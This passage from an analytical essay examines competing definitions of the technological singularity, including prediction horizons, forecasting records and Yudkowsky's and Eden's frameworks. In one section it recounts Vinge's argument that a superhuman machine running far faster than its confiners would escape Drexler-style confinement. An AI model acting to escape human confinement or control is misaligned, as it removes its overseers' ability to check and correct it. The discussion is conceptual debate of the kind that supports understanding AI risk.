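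The weakest step in Logan's argument is from emotion to language. He could not imagine how a computer might develop language, but language models now write essays and hold conversations without living bodies. He could reply that they don't have language in his sense because they have no wish to communicate. Even if that is true, he would still need to show that a machine without this kind of language must think less well than people do. Damasio's work doesn't show this, because it concerns how humans reason and leaves open whether other systems could reason differently. To his credit, Logan presents his view as a belief, recalling that people once "proved" heavier-than-air flight impossible.

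If the definition required consciousness, it would be very hard to establish that a singularity had happened, because, as Chalmers notes, nobody has a "consciousness meter". Even if a machine outperformed every living scientist, novelist and negotiator, people could still argue about whether the singularity had come. Consciousness is also not enough for a singularity, since a conscious machine with the abilities of a mouse would be far less intelligent than humans.

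### A mind made of many people

In the collective version, people become parts of something larger. Sandberg names Teilhard de Chardin, the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin and the systems theorist Francis Heylighen as proponents. Turchin's term *metasystem transition* means the emergence of a new level of control over previously separate systems, as when single cells came together to form animals. At first the control does little more than coordinate the parts, but later the parts specialise and the control improves. The parts remain different from one another but often can't survive alone. On this view, some or all of humanity could become a superorganism.

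Heylighen explains what might drive this. Competition for scarce resources rewards doing more with less, which makes it cheaper to move goods and information over long distances. People also influence each other indirectly through what they leave in a shared environment, much as ants follow scent trails. A programmer who publishes a solution saves thousands of others from having to find it, and some of them improve the tools for publishing. Sandberg reports that Heylighen compares this to a model of population *N* and technology *T*:

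*dN/dt = a(bT − N)N* and *dT/dt = cNT*

The feedback loop is the same as in Kremer's model, except that the population takes time to reach *bT*, the number that technology can support. If population stays close to that limit, technology follows *dT/dt = bcT²*, which is hyperbolic growth. World population stopped growing hyperbolically decades ago. Heylighen replies that people began to have fewer children and invest more in each, so technology now depends less on the number of people. On this account, the population figures don't contradict the model, but the evidence for continued acceleration has to come from technology.

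Someone who expects a collective mind is committed to a new level of control, which may or may not be more intelligent than its members. Hutter observes that an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and its quality. The collective doesn't have to be conscious, although Vinge's phrase about networks that "wake up" suggests it might be. Its members can remain the same people, but they lose some independence, like a liver cell that can't leave the liver.

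Such a transition is hard to date. Sandberg says it is undefined without a detailed model of the parts. Veitas and Weinbaum already describe society as a superorganism and count companies and cities among its agents. They trace the process back about 2.5 million years to the first toolmakers and regard it as continuous, so on their view there is no event to predict. A proponent could make the claim testable by naming something people can now do independently, such as run a farm or start a company, and predicting a date by which they will be able to do it only under the direction of the larger system.

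### Four hard cases

| Case | Smarter-than-human mind | Merger with machines | Conscious machine | Collective mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman at mathematics, poor at ordinary tasks | Only if one field is enough | No | No | No |
| Human mind run 1,000 times faster | Only if speed counts | Only if it is an upload, the person survives and speed counts | Only if it is conscious and speed counts | No |
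| Large organisation | Only if a group can be one mind | No | Only if the group itself is conscious | Only if it controls its members as a body controls its cells |
| Superhuman mind that never acts | Yes | No | Only if it is conscious | No |

The mathematician fails Good's test, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity, but it might pass a test based on averages. Hutter takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, scored from 0 to 1. Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and a person scores 0.6 on each. A machine scores 1.0 on three mathematical kinds and 0.3 on the other seven. Its average is 0.51, so the person counts as more intelligent. If the mathematical tasks count double, the machine's average rises to 0.62 and the machine counts as more intelligent. Hutter's measure formally fixes the weights by giving more to simpler environments,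 but a critic could ask why simplicity should decide which is more intelligent.

A human mind running a thousand times faster would live through a year in less than nine hours. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity". He contrasts it with strong superhumanity, a difference in kind, and asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A fast human mind could still achieve things that no one has lived long enough to do. But the outside world would not speed up with it, and an experiment that took a day would feel to it like almost three years. As Hutter points out, it would therefore think more about each decision but have less new information to think about. It would beat everyone on a timed test, but its performance would be ordinary if the time were measured by its own clock.

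Hutter also considers a whole society that runs on computers. If its inhabitants and their surroundings speed up equally, he says, they notice nothing except that the outside world seems to slow down. To outsiders, the society seems to speed up. They can record it and play it back in slow motion for a while, but they fall further behind. Eventually they may see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither side experiences one. Under the institute's definition, the question can be answered if the two sides can still communicate. Outsiders can set difficult problems whose solutions are easy to check, and see whether the society solves any that no human could solve in any amount of time. Without such contact, they can measure the society's speed or energy use, but not its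 intelligence.

A large company can design an airliner, which no single person could. Vinge was willing to regard a well-organised group as "a combination organism", and his network route counts people and computers together. If a company is a mind, and surpassing individual humans in one field is enough to make a mind greater than human, then such minds have existed for a long time and the singularity is in the past. Bostrom's requirement of superiority in practically every field helps to exclude companies, since a company can take weeks over a decision that one person could make in a minute. Muehlhauser and Salamon avoid the problem more completely by comparing machines with humanity as a whole, which already includes every company.

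The mind that never acts satisfies the institute's definition on the day its builders finish it, even if they lock it away. It also satisfies Vinge's statement that superhumanity is the essence of the singularity, but not his description of an "intellectual runaway". The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results, but Vinge thought such confinement was unlikely to last. He replied that a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would surely find a way out, since each of their days would give it more than 2,700 years to plan. Drexler's arrangement would at least let people compare the machine's answers with those of human experts. If the machine is never allowed to answer anything, its builders will have no test results to show that its mind is greater than human.

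## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Some writers define the singularity as the point beyond which people can no longer predict what will happen. By this definition, the arrival of a superhuman machine would not be a singularity if its builders locked it away and never consulted it, because the future would be no harder to predict.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge is the main proponent of this view, and his reasoning comes down to three steps:

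1. Once minds greater than human exist, they will drive events.
2. People cannot model such minds.
3. People therefore cannot predict those events.

Vinge doesn't lay the argument out like this in his 1993 essay. He supports the claim about modelling mostly with analogies to animals and the experience of science fiction writers like himself. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and he reports that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future, and even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to an era after humans.

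Vinge met the problem early in his career. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he proposed a story about a person with amplified intelligence to the editor John W. Campbell, who replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The hero of "Bookworm, Run!", which Vinge published in 1966, is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, a level that a human author can portray.

A novelist has to think a character's thoughts before she can write them down, so she can't give a character a thought that would be beyond her however long she worked on it. She can still portray a mind faster than her own, because she can spend a month on a deduction that her detective makes in a second, and she can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. She can also portray the results achieved by a better mind, for example by having a character cure cancer without describing the cure.

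The speed of the transition determines how suddenly prediction fails. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff may last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, like an avalanche or an earthquake.

In a hard takeoff, people cannot predict when it will start or what will follow. In a soft takeoff, prediction would fail gradually rather than on a single day. Forecasters would see less and less far ahead, but they could revise their forecasts as they went. Vinge hoped that researchers with enhanced intelligence might keep up with events for longer.

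### Who cannot predict what

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes trying to organise a proper examination of the idea in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, and Vinge replied to the 13 who did. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) then debated the concept for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

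In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had chosen the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. This is much milder than "completely unknowable", his phrase in *Wired*, because people might still be able to predict events with the more complicated description. Vinge called the mild form "very credible" but said his intuition still favoured the strong form.

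To test either form, one has to specify who is predicting what, how far ahead and how precisely. These details matter because an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the minute a century ahead, while nobody can predict next month's share prices to the penny. Stated precisely, the strong claim is that once greater minds drive events, no unaided human can predict anything important about those events better than chance, even a short time ahead. Mitchell Porter joked on the mailing list that he had discovered what would happen after the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, a method no unaided human could improve on if the strong claim is true.

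The choice of forecaster matters most. Michael Lorrey argued in the same debate that the singularity always stays in the future, because people who become more intelligent can also see further ahead. Vinge replied that someone who became greater than human would indeed regard it as a horizon, meaning a limit that recedes as one approaches. He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and doubted that the person would remain the same person. He wrote that a child might be described as an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description doesn't seem to fit.

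Vinge's concession means that a singularity in this sense comes at different times for different people, depending on what they can understand, and may never come for someone whose abilities keep pace. A forecast that "the singularity will come by 2045" would have to specify whose predictions will fail by then.

How predictable the future is also depends on what is being forecast. Damien Sullivan gave the example of people dissolving into a fluid mixture of thinking abilities. A science-fiction writer might be unable to imagine any story set in such a world, while an economist might record only "a modest increase in GNP".

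Vinge thought that people could predict the approach of the singularity. In 1998 he suggested watching how engineers built very large systems. If they stuck to deterministic methods, he would bet on failure, because the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in hardware added the same fixed amount. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. He was roughly right about the methods, since engineers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line.

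### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky (2007) states the strong claim most clearly, though he classes himself with a different school. According to this claim, you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. He illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. You would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue did to know where it would move.

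A club player facing Deep Blue can predict the result of the game much more reliably than the moves. If he could guess each of Deep Blue's moves correctly half the time, his chance of guessing all 40 moves of a game would be about one in a trillion, yet he can be almost certain that Deep Blue will beat him. Under the Elo rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points on average, and a player rated 800 points above should score 99 percent. As the gap in skill grows, the result becomes easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to guess.

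People who can't model a greater mind may still be able to predict the events it causes. The club player's forecast depends on knowing that Deep Blue is stronger, that it plays to win, and what counts as winning.

People might know only that a superhuman mind was stronger than they were. Bostrom argued in the 1998 discussion that its creators could influence what it valued, and that anyone who knew its values could predict a good deal about the world it would make. He added that working out which arrangement of matter best served those values might still be very hard. If people don't know its aims, the chess case supports only the conditional forecast that if the mind wants something possible, it will probably get it.

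Vinge had made a forecast of the same kind. He recalled suggesting that, after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that some goals, such as sending signals faster than light, are probably out of reach for any mind, and Vinge accepted that nobody can attain some clear goals. Anyone who knows of such a limit can rule out certain futures without knowing what the mind wants.

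Chess also makes forecasting look easier than it would be. Deep Blue could only make legal chess moves, whereas a greater mind acting in the world might find options that nobody knew existed. Such options would make the mind more likely to achieve its aims, but they would also make the side effects much harder to foresee. A forecaster who knew that the mind wanted to build an enormous computer could predict with some confidence that the computer would be built, but not what would happen to the people who lived on the site.

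### Goldfish and insects

Vinge compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, and that their failure has little to do with how far below humans they are on some scale of intelligence. People can think abstractly, and groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He argued that anything with a human level of cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way.

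Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He also increasingly found a more level-headed picture of superhumanity plausible. People are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their minds, and the same might be true of a superhuman. Its conscious mind might be no deeper than a person's but would draw on a vastly more complex unconscious organisation, so it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. We could follow how it made decisions without knowing where its hunches came from.

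Sullivan went further than Hanson in the discussion. He compared the difference between minds to the difference between an old computer and a new one. The new computer has more memory and runs faster, but it can't do anything different in kind. In his view, an open-minded person with enough time and data should be able to understand anything a greater mind could do.

This is a good answer to the claim that greater minds would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the claim that they would be unpredictable, because a prediction has a deadline. Suppose a machine makes a plan in a day and carries it out within a week, and a team of experts needs a year to understand it. The experts can understand the plan, but 51 weeks too late to predict anything. Hanson's general understanding is useful to a forecaster only if it comes before the event.

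The programmer Hal Finney offered a better reply, which is that some prediction is possible without understanding. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, he observed, but it flees large animals, and some of the people it flees do want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. They predict human behaviour by instinct, well enough in the few respects that matter to them, so people might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans.

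Finney's comparison shows that a much simpler creature can predict some of what a cleverer one does. But insects evolved their instincts over a vast number of generations living near large animals, and those instincts can fail when something new appears, as when moths circle electric lamps. People would at first have no such history with superhuman minds, though over time they might learn to predict some of the minds' behaviour from experience.

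Hanson ended the debate disappointed. He wrote that he had expected to examine a specific theory, but Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. This is a fair criticism of the milder claim as Vinge stated it. "Less understandable" is a definite claim only if someone says how to measure understanding, for example by successful prediction.

### Speed and small causes

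People can also lose the ability to predict without any mind greater than theirs being involved, because change may be too fast to follow. Suppose a research institute needs six months to collect data and publish a forecast. If a generation of technology lasts two years, the forecast is useful for the remaining 18 months. If a generation lasts six months, the forecast is out of date on the day it appears.

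In 1993, Vinge thought he already saw signs of this. When he began to write, his ideas took decades to enter the general culture, but now the delay seemed more like 18 months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Finney expected laboratories to produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, so that some people would rush ahead while others held back. Hanson answered that people had always had many more ideas than they could put into practice, and that this had long limited the pace of change. If he is right, forecasters can watch an idea for years before it has much effect.

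Small causes with large effects can defeat prediction even when change is slow. In an 1873 essay on science and free will, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the term "singular points" for conditions in which a tiny influence decides a large outcome. His examples include a loose rock balanced on a mountainside, which a slight push can send down either side, and a word that starts a war. Without denying that the same causes always have the same effects, he thought this principle was of little use for prediction because exactly the same conditions never occur twice. His use of "singular" for a limit on prediction predates Vinge's article in *Omni* by 110 years.

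In some systems every moment is like this, and errors keep growing. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic. If an error doubles every month and a forecaster starts with an error of one part in a thousand, the error is as large as the quantity itself after ten months. Measuring a thousand times more accurately buys only another ten months. In general, if *d* is the time an error takes to double, the prediction horizon is

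*T = d · log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)*

In a chaotic system, the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even enormous improvements in measurement lengthen it only a little. The same formula would apply to a superhuman mind, so chaos would limit its predictions too.

Hamacher applied this idea to technology in 2006, in response to growth models by Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil. As Sandberg reports, he complained that their models left out competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. He used a "cobweb" model of a market instead, in which the quantity on sale this season sets the price, and producers use that price to decide how much to make next season:

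*pₜ₊₁ = D(qₜ)* and *qₜ₊₁ = S⁻¹(pₜ₊₁)*

Here *q* is the quantity, *p* is the price, *D* gives the price buyers will pay for a quantity, and *S⁻¹* gives the quantity producers will supply at a price. Depending on the two curves, the market may settle, swing between fixed levels or become chaotic.

A simple chaotic rule, which is not Hamacher's own, illustrates the last case. Let *q* be this season's output as a fraction of the largest possible output, and let next season's fraction be 4*q*(1 − *q*). After eight seasons, *q* is 0.45 if it started at 0.300 and 0.72 if it started at 0.301. Nobody who measured the starting output only to the nearest hundredth could predict the output eight seasons later, although the rule is known exactly and involves no chance. The long-run average is still predictable, and for almost every starting value it is one half.

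In Hamacher's model, a prediction horizon became more likely as he changed the settings to imitate one technology replacing another. Ordinary firms competing to sell new products could therefore make a market's future unpredictable. But the model doesn't show that real markets for technology are chaotic, and it allows for a horizon in some markets but not others.

| Cause of unpredictability | Whose predictions fail | What would help | Does it need a greater mind? |
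|---|---|---|---|
| A cleverer agent | Those of anyone less capable than the agent | Knowing its aims and limits | Yes |
| Change too fast to follow | Those of anyone slower than the change | Faster data and faster forecasts | No |
| Sensitivity to small causes | Everyone's, including a greater mind's | More accurate measurement, though only slightly | No |

Unpredictable markets or a bewildering pace of change would be evidence of a singularity in Vinge's sense only if a greater-than-human intelligence were causing them.

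### Promises that the strong claim rules out

If nobody can predict anything important about the world after the singularity, nobody can predict that it will bring abundance, immortality or ruin. People who hold the strong claim break this commitment more often than any other, and many of them describe the future after saying that it is unknowable.

Vinge also made predictions about the world after the singularity. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he says that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives. He then argues that a world ruled by greater minds would still have plenty of uses for machines of human ability, some of them so single-minded that people today would consider them mentally ill. In the *Whole Earth Review* version, he also describes the best outcome he could hope for, a golden age in which people become their own successors and can achieve immortality.

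Some of these statements are only about what might happen. Someone who holds the strong claim can say that extinction or immortality is possible, but not that either is likely, or even that the two are equally likely, because those are forecasts. But Vinge often goes further. He says our best guesses about the later world come from thinking about minds that differ from ours in kind, which implies that some guesses are better than others. One of his replies in 1998 came with an essay that he introduced, with a smile, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". In it, minds merge and split apart, and the losers in a competition live on as part of the winners.

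Hanson wanted Vinge to tell his admirers to stop using the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans and that, if the takeoff was soft, such speculation was "a matter of life and death". That position is sensible only for someone who holds the mild claim. Bostrom had noted that if people couldn't anticipate anything about the later world, they would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way. Under the strong claim, careful preparation is no more likely to help than carelessness.

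The same applies to people who expect a good outcome. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge found this appealing but was wary of it, because many of the most persuasive ideologies have combined the same two claims. A forecaster who promises abundance has to believe that greater minds will be able and willing to provide it, while one who predicts ruin has to believe that those minds' aims will conflict with human survival and that people won't be able to stop them. Both forecasts rely on the kind of reasoning that works in chess, so both require knowledge of a greater mind's aims, which the strong claim says nobody can have.

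### Measuring a prediction horizon

Sandberg thinks historical growth data probably can't support or refute claims about a prediction horizon. A record of scored forecasts would be more useful because it measures prediction directly.

One standard method is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If 30 percent of the events in a set of questions happen, someone who answers "30 percent" every time averages 0.21, so forecasters who average less than that know something beyond the base rate.

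The prediction horizon is the lead time at which forecasters' advantage over the base rate disappears. Suppose a group averages 0.11 on questions one year ahead, 0.15 at two years and 0.21 at five, and its horizon is five years. If a later, equally skilled group averages 0.21 at two years, on equally hard questions with the same base rate, the horizon has shrunk by three years. Someone could predict that by 2035 the horizon of the best human forecasters will be less than six months for a fixed range of questions about technology and the economy. That prediction is false if they still beat the base rate a year ahead in 2035.

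The hard part is keeping the questions equally difficult from one period to the next. Organisers of forecasting contests tend to ask about whatever seems uncertain at the time, and that changes. Questions with obvious answers would make the prediction horizon look long in any period.

A forecasting horizon can shrink solely because technology changes faster. If technological generations shorten from two years to six months and the horizon shrinks from four years to one, forecasters can still predict two generations ahead. To test whether forecasts fail because of a greater mind or because of chaos, one could give the same forecasting questions to people and to the most capable machines. If the machines beat the base rate at lead times where people can't, people have reached a limit of their own abilities. If the machines do no better than people, chaos is one possible reason.

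### Forecasts of AI in 2026

AI forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than a decade. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that an expert panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, put it at 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for the first general AI system was October 2032 as of July 2026.

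Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates are also conditional. Someone who accepted both of the experts' median answers, an 80 percent chance that the condition is met and a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 if it is, would give about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

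Even a real disagreement of 18 years would not show that the date is unpredictable. If the Metaculus forecasters turn out to be right for good reasons, the date was predictable and the experts missed it. Agreement would not show that the date is predictable either, since everyone could be wrong. These forecasts are also about when minds that equal or exceed ours will arrive, whereas the strong claim is about what happens afterwards, which people could know nothing about even if they predicted the year of arrival exactly.

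Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. In 1993, Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was also too early. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that results on recent tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

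Consistent underestimation of the speed of progress is evidence of bias rather than of a prediction horizon, which requires errors that nobody could have corrected in advance. If experts always expect an advance to take twice as long as it does, anyone who notices can halve their estimates.

Simple extrapolation has also worked on at least one measure. Epoch estimated a trend of about 15 points a year on its Capabilities Index, using data up to December 2025. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below GPT-6 Astra's actual score. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasters are already losing the ability to predict a year ahead. But it is a single check, chosen after the result was known, and an index of test scores doesn't predict how AI will affect jobs or politics.

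A good forecasting record would be evidence against a soft takeoff already being under way, because the prediction horizon should shrink for years during a soft takeoff. It would be almost no evidence about a hard takeoff, which Vinge expected to come without obvious warning, so forecasters could beat the base rate every year until the week it began.

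## Whether the word has one meaning or borrows its force

People who expect a singularity disagree about all five test questions. The table compares the main technological definitions. Hanson's jump has its own row because its curve differs from that of Kurzweil's smooth acceleration.

| Definition | Quantity or state | Shape | Point, period or threshold | Prediction | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
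| Growth to infinity | A quantity such as population or output | Any curve that reaches infinity at a finite date | Point | Possible until that date | The date passes and the quantity is still finite |
| Accelerating change | Technology, usually computing per dollar | Exponential or faster, but always finite | Period | Possible decades ahead | Progress leaves the curve for longer than a limit set beforehand |
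| Jump between growth rates | World output | Steady growth, then much faster steady growth | Period | Better for the new rate than for the date | No sharp fall in the doubling time by a stated date |
| Intelligence explosion | Machine intelligence | Rapid rise driven by recursive self-improvement | Period | No claim | AI systems do all AI research but stay near the human level |
| Minds greater than human | The existence of such a mind | Any | Threshold | No claim | No such mind exists by a stated date |
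| Limit on prediction | What people can forecast | Any | Point or period, different for each forecaster | Impossible afterwards | People still beat chance once greater minds drive events |

Only the intelligence explosion definition requires AI. The first minds greater than human could be enhanced people, and the 1960 population curve rises toward infinity without any assumption about computers.

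The word also has looser uses. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes Kurzweil's use, for an upheaval in every part of human life, from a business use, for the disruption of individual industries by exponentially improving technologies.

### Four futures

Four imagined futures show how far apart the definitions are.

- **The steady century.** From 2027 to 2127 the price of computing halves every two years and world output grows by 3 percent a year. Computing becomes about a million billion times cheaper and output rises 19-fold, but the best human specialists still outperform every machine.
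- **The tenfold speed-up.** In the 2040s cheap robots raise the growth of world output from 3 to 30 percent a year. Growth then stays at 30 percent for twenty years, in which output rises 190-fold. No machine thinks better than its owners.
- **The slow arrival.** Human engineers improve machines by the same small amount every year. In 2090, after six decades of this, one machine surpasses the best people in every field. People still make the decisions, and the economy also grows by equal amounts instead of equal percentages.
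- **The war.** A nuclear war in 2050 destroys governments, harvests and trade. AI plays no part in it. For years afterwards, the best forecasters do no better than chance even a month ahead.

| Definition | Steady century | Tenfold speed-up | Slow arrival | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to infinity | No | No | No | No |
| Accelerating change | Yes, if exponential growth is enough | Yes for the pace, no for the smooth curve | No | No |
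| Jump between growth rates | No | Only if a ninefold jump is enough | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | No | No | No | No |
| Minds greater than human | No | No | Yes | No |
| Limit on prediction | No | No | No | Only if greater minds don't have to cause it |

A century of exponential growth with a constant doubling time would refute Kurzweil's law, which requires doubling times to keep shrinking. It counts as accelerating change only under Sandberg's broader wording, "exponentially or faster". Even then, no date in the century stands out, because an exponential curve has no particular point where it turns sharply upward.

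Jones would not call the speed-up a singularity, just as he does not call the industrial revolution one, because the faster growth rate stabilizes. Hanson might accept it, but the doubling time falls only from 23 years to 2.6, which makes growth about nine times faster, compared with at least 60 times in each of his two historical jumps.

The war doesn't meet Vinge's definition because no greater-than-human mind causes the confusion. But people often leave out the greater minds and define the singularity as a point beyond which nobody can predict, which fits the war exactly. The war also fits the end of Ulam's sentence, where human affairs can't continue as we know them.

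A more eventful future would meet more of the definitions. Suppose AI systems improve themselves from the human level to superintelligence in two years, output settles into doubling every month, and nobody can forecast anything important a week ahead. That future would include a jump, an explosion, the arrival of greater minds and a limit on prediction. But no future can meet every definition if growth to infinity and Kurzweil's law are about the same quantity, because the first requires that quantity to be infinite on some date and the second requires it to be finite on every date.

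### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky traced much of the confusion to three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The *accelerating change* school holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so people who expect only as much change as they have already seen will underestimate the future. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when AI will arrive.

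The *event horizon* school, Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's position, expects smarter-than-human minds to make the future different in kind. In the strong version, nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict that future at all.

The *intelligence explosion* school, in which Yudkowsky places himself and Good, expects smarter minds to build still smarter ones. In the strong version, this feedback resembles a nuclear chain reaction and raises intelligence far above the human level before physical limits stop it.

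Whether the chain reaction continues depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement sets off on average. If the number is 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements, including the first. At 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first contains about 117 improvements. The number doesn't determine how fast this happens. With ten years between rounds, fifty rounds would take five centuries, so Yudkowsky adds that progress will run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

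Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what greater minds will do, which is impossible if the strong event-horizon claim is true. They also assume that the old curve will still hold once such minds do the research, whereas under the strong explosion claim progress would be much faster by then. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the strong explosion and event-horizon claims conflict, but "intelligence will surge until it nears the physical limits" is itself a prediction about greater minds.

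The three claims are consistent if each applies to a different period: smooth curves until greater minds arrive, then an explosion, then unpredictability. Many enthusiasts may have this sequence in mind. Kurzweil can't adopt it, though, because he needs his curve to continue for the sixteen years between his predicted dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045). The other two schools expect the curve to fail at some point in that period.

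Yudkowsky also expects more from a definition than answers to the five questions. The Extropians once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. This definition specifies a quantity, a shape and a point, but Yudkowsky complained that it came without premises or consequences. Modis's argument from S-curves would supply some premises.

He is less reliable on history. He calls Vinge's meaning the original one, although Ulam's sentence came first and was about accelerating progress.

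### Can three features unite the definitions?

Amnon Eden, who co-edited a 2013 volume of essays and rebuttals on the singularity, concludes in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *The Technological Singularity* (Singularity Hypothesis, 2016), which gives a shorter statement of the same definition, concedes that accounts of the term conflict and that this has led people to doubt whether it means anything.

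Eden describes acceleration as growth in some quantity such as intelligence, output or computing per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which IQ tests no longer measure anything useful.

None of the four futures has all three features. The speed-up has acceleration and discontinuity, the slow arrival has superintelligence, the war has only discontinuity, and the steady century has at most acceleration.

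Several well-known definitions also lack at least one of the three. The Singularity Institute required only a smarter-than-human mind, which could arrive without any acceleration. Hanson, whom Eden lists among the people who elaborated the term, counts the beginnings of farming and industry as singularities, and neither produced a superintelligence. He uses the same definition for every singularity, and it doesn't include superintelligence, so the objection would hold even if Eden's claim covered only accounts of this century.

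Eden's claim is also hard to refute, because "careful" can exclude any account that doesn't fit. To make it testable, Eden would have to say what makes an account careful without mentioning the three features.

Discontinuity is the weakest of the three. Eden allows it to last from a few hours to several decades, and a change spread over decades is a discontinuity only in the sense that historians might date a new period from it. Eden compares it to an event horizon, but a traveller crossing an event horizon encounters no discontinuity there.

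The failure of IQ tests doesn't show a break either. An IQ score describes a person's position among other people, and on the usual scale about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more. The test stops being informative just above the best human, however smoothly a machine reached that level.

The physicist Eric Chaisson measures evolution by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, which puts galaxies, animals and aeroplanes on a single rising scale. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier increases in complexity. Eden therefore discusses him among the critics of the singularity. By the same standard, Altman is also a critic, because he describes progress in *The Gentle Singularity* as "one smooth curve" and expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit".

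Eden also distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which people often present as a threat to human existence, from a singularity of enhanced people, which they usually present as an escape from disease and ageing. Both have all three features, so someone who learns only that a singularity is coming can't tell whether to expect a disaster or a great benefit.

Eden's three features work better as a definition of one demanding scenario, close to the intelligence explosion that Chalmers describes. Anyone who predicts that scenario needs evidence for all three features, and the prediction can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

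An article from the University of Sydney (2026) claims that the term "has a precise meaning". It attributes to Vinge a definition in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. This definition is fairly precise, but it is one reading of Vinge, who also allowed that enhanced people, or networks of people and computers, could bring about the singularity.

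It also adds control, which is missing from Sandberg's nine meanings and differs from prediction. A chess player can switch off a program whose moves she can't predict, and a passenger can know where a train is going without being able to stop it.

### The charge of borrowed force

If "singularity" has no single meaning, its appeal must have another source. Critics say the word borrows authority from mathematics and physics, or emotion from religion, which makes a claim sound more exact or more momentous than the speaker has shown it to be.

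In a reply to a reader on Backreaction, Hossenfelder wrote that she was being uncharitable to the word "singularity", not the idea. She could imagine prediction becoming impossible in practice, since predicting an AI's behavior might require something more powerful than that AI.

The writer Brad Templeton argued in 2004 that the word fails both of its audiences. According to 4brad's *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, it is wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. (Templeton himself describes 1/*x* as rising "exponentially" near zero, when its growth is hyperbolic, so even a critic can let the mathematical meaning slip.)

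His example of a real singularity in Vinge's sense is the origin of language. Nobody could have explained poetry to people who lived before language, yet no one could identify the moment when a language fit for Shakespeare arose. Templeton suggested the image of a blind corner, a sharp turn that people can't see around until they reach it, though he admitted that it leaves out acceleration.

His readers suggested "phase change", "tipping point" and "the Spike". One defended "singularity" on the ground that people just need a pronounceable label that nobody has taken. A word can outgrow its origin when people agree on what it now means. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but physicists can talk about splitting atoms without confusion because they agree on what an atom is. People who hear "singularity" without a definition have little to go on except the idea of a singularity in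 physics.

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought people had used it in too many confused senses, and that it had picked up utopian and almost religious overtones.

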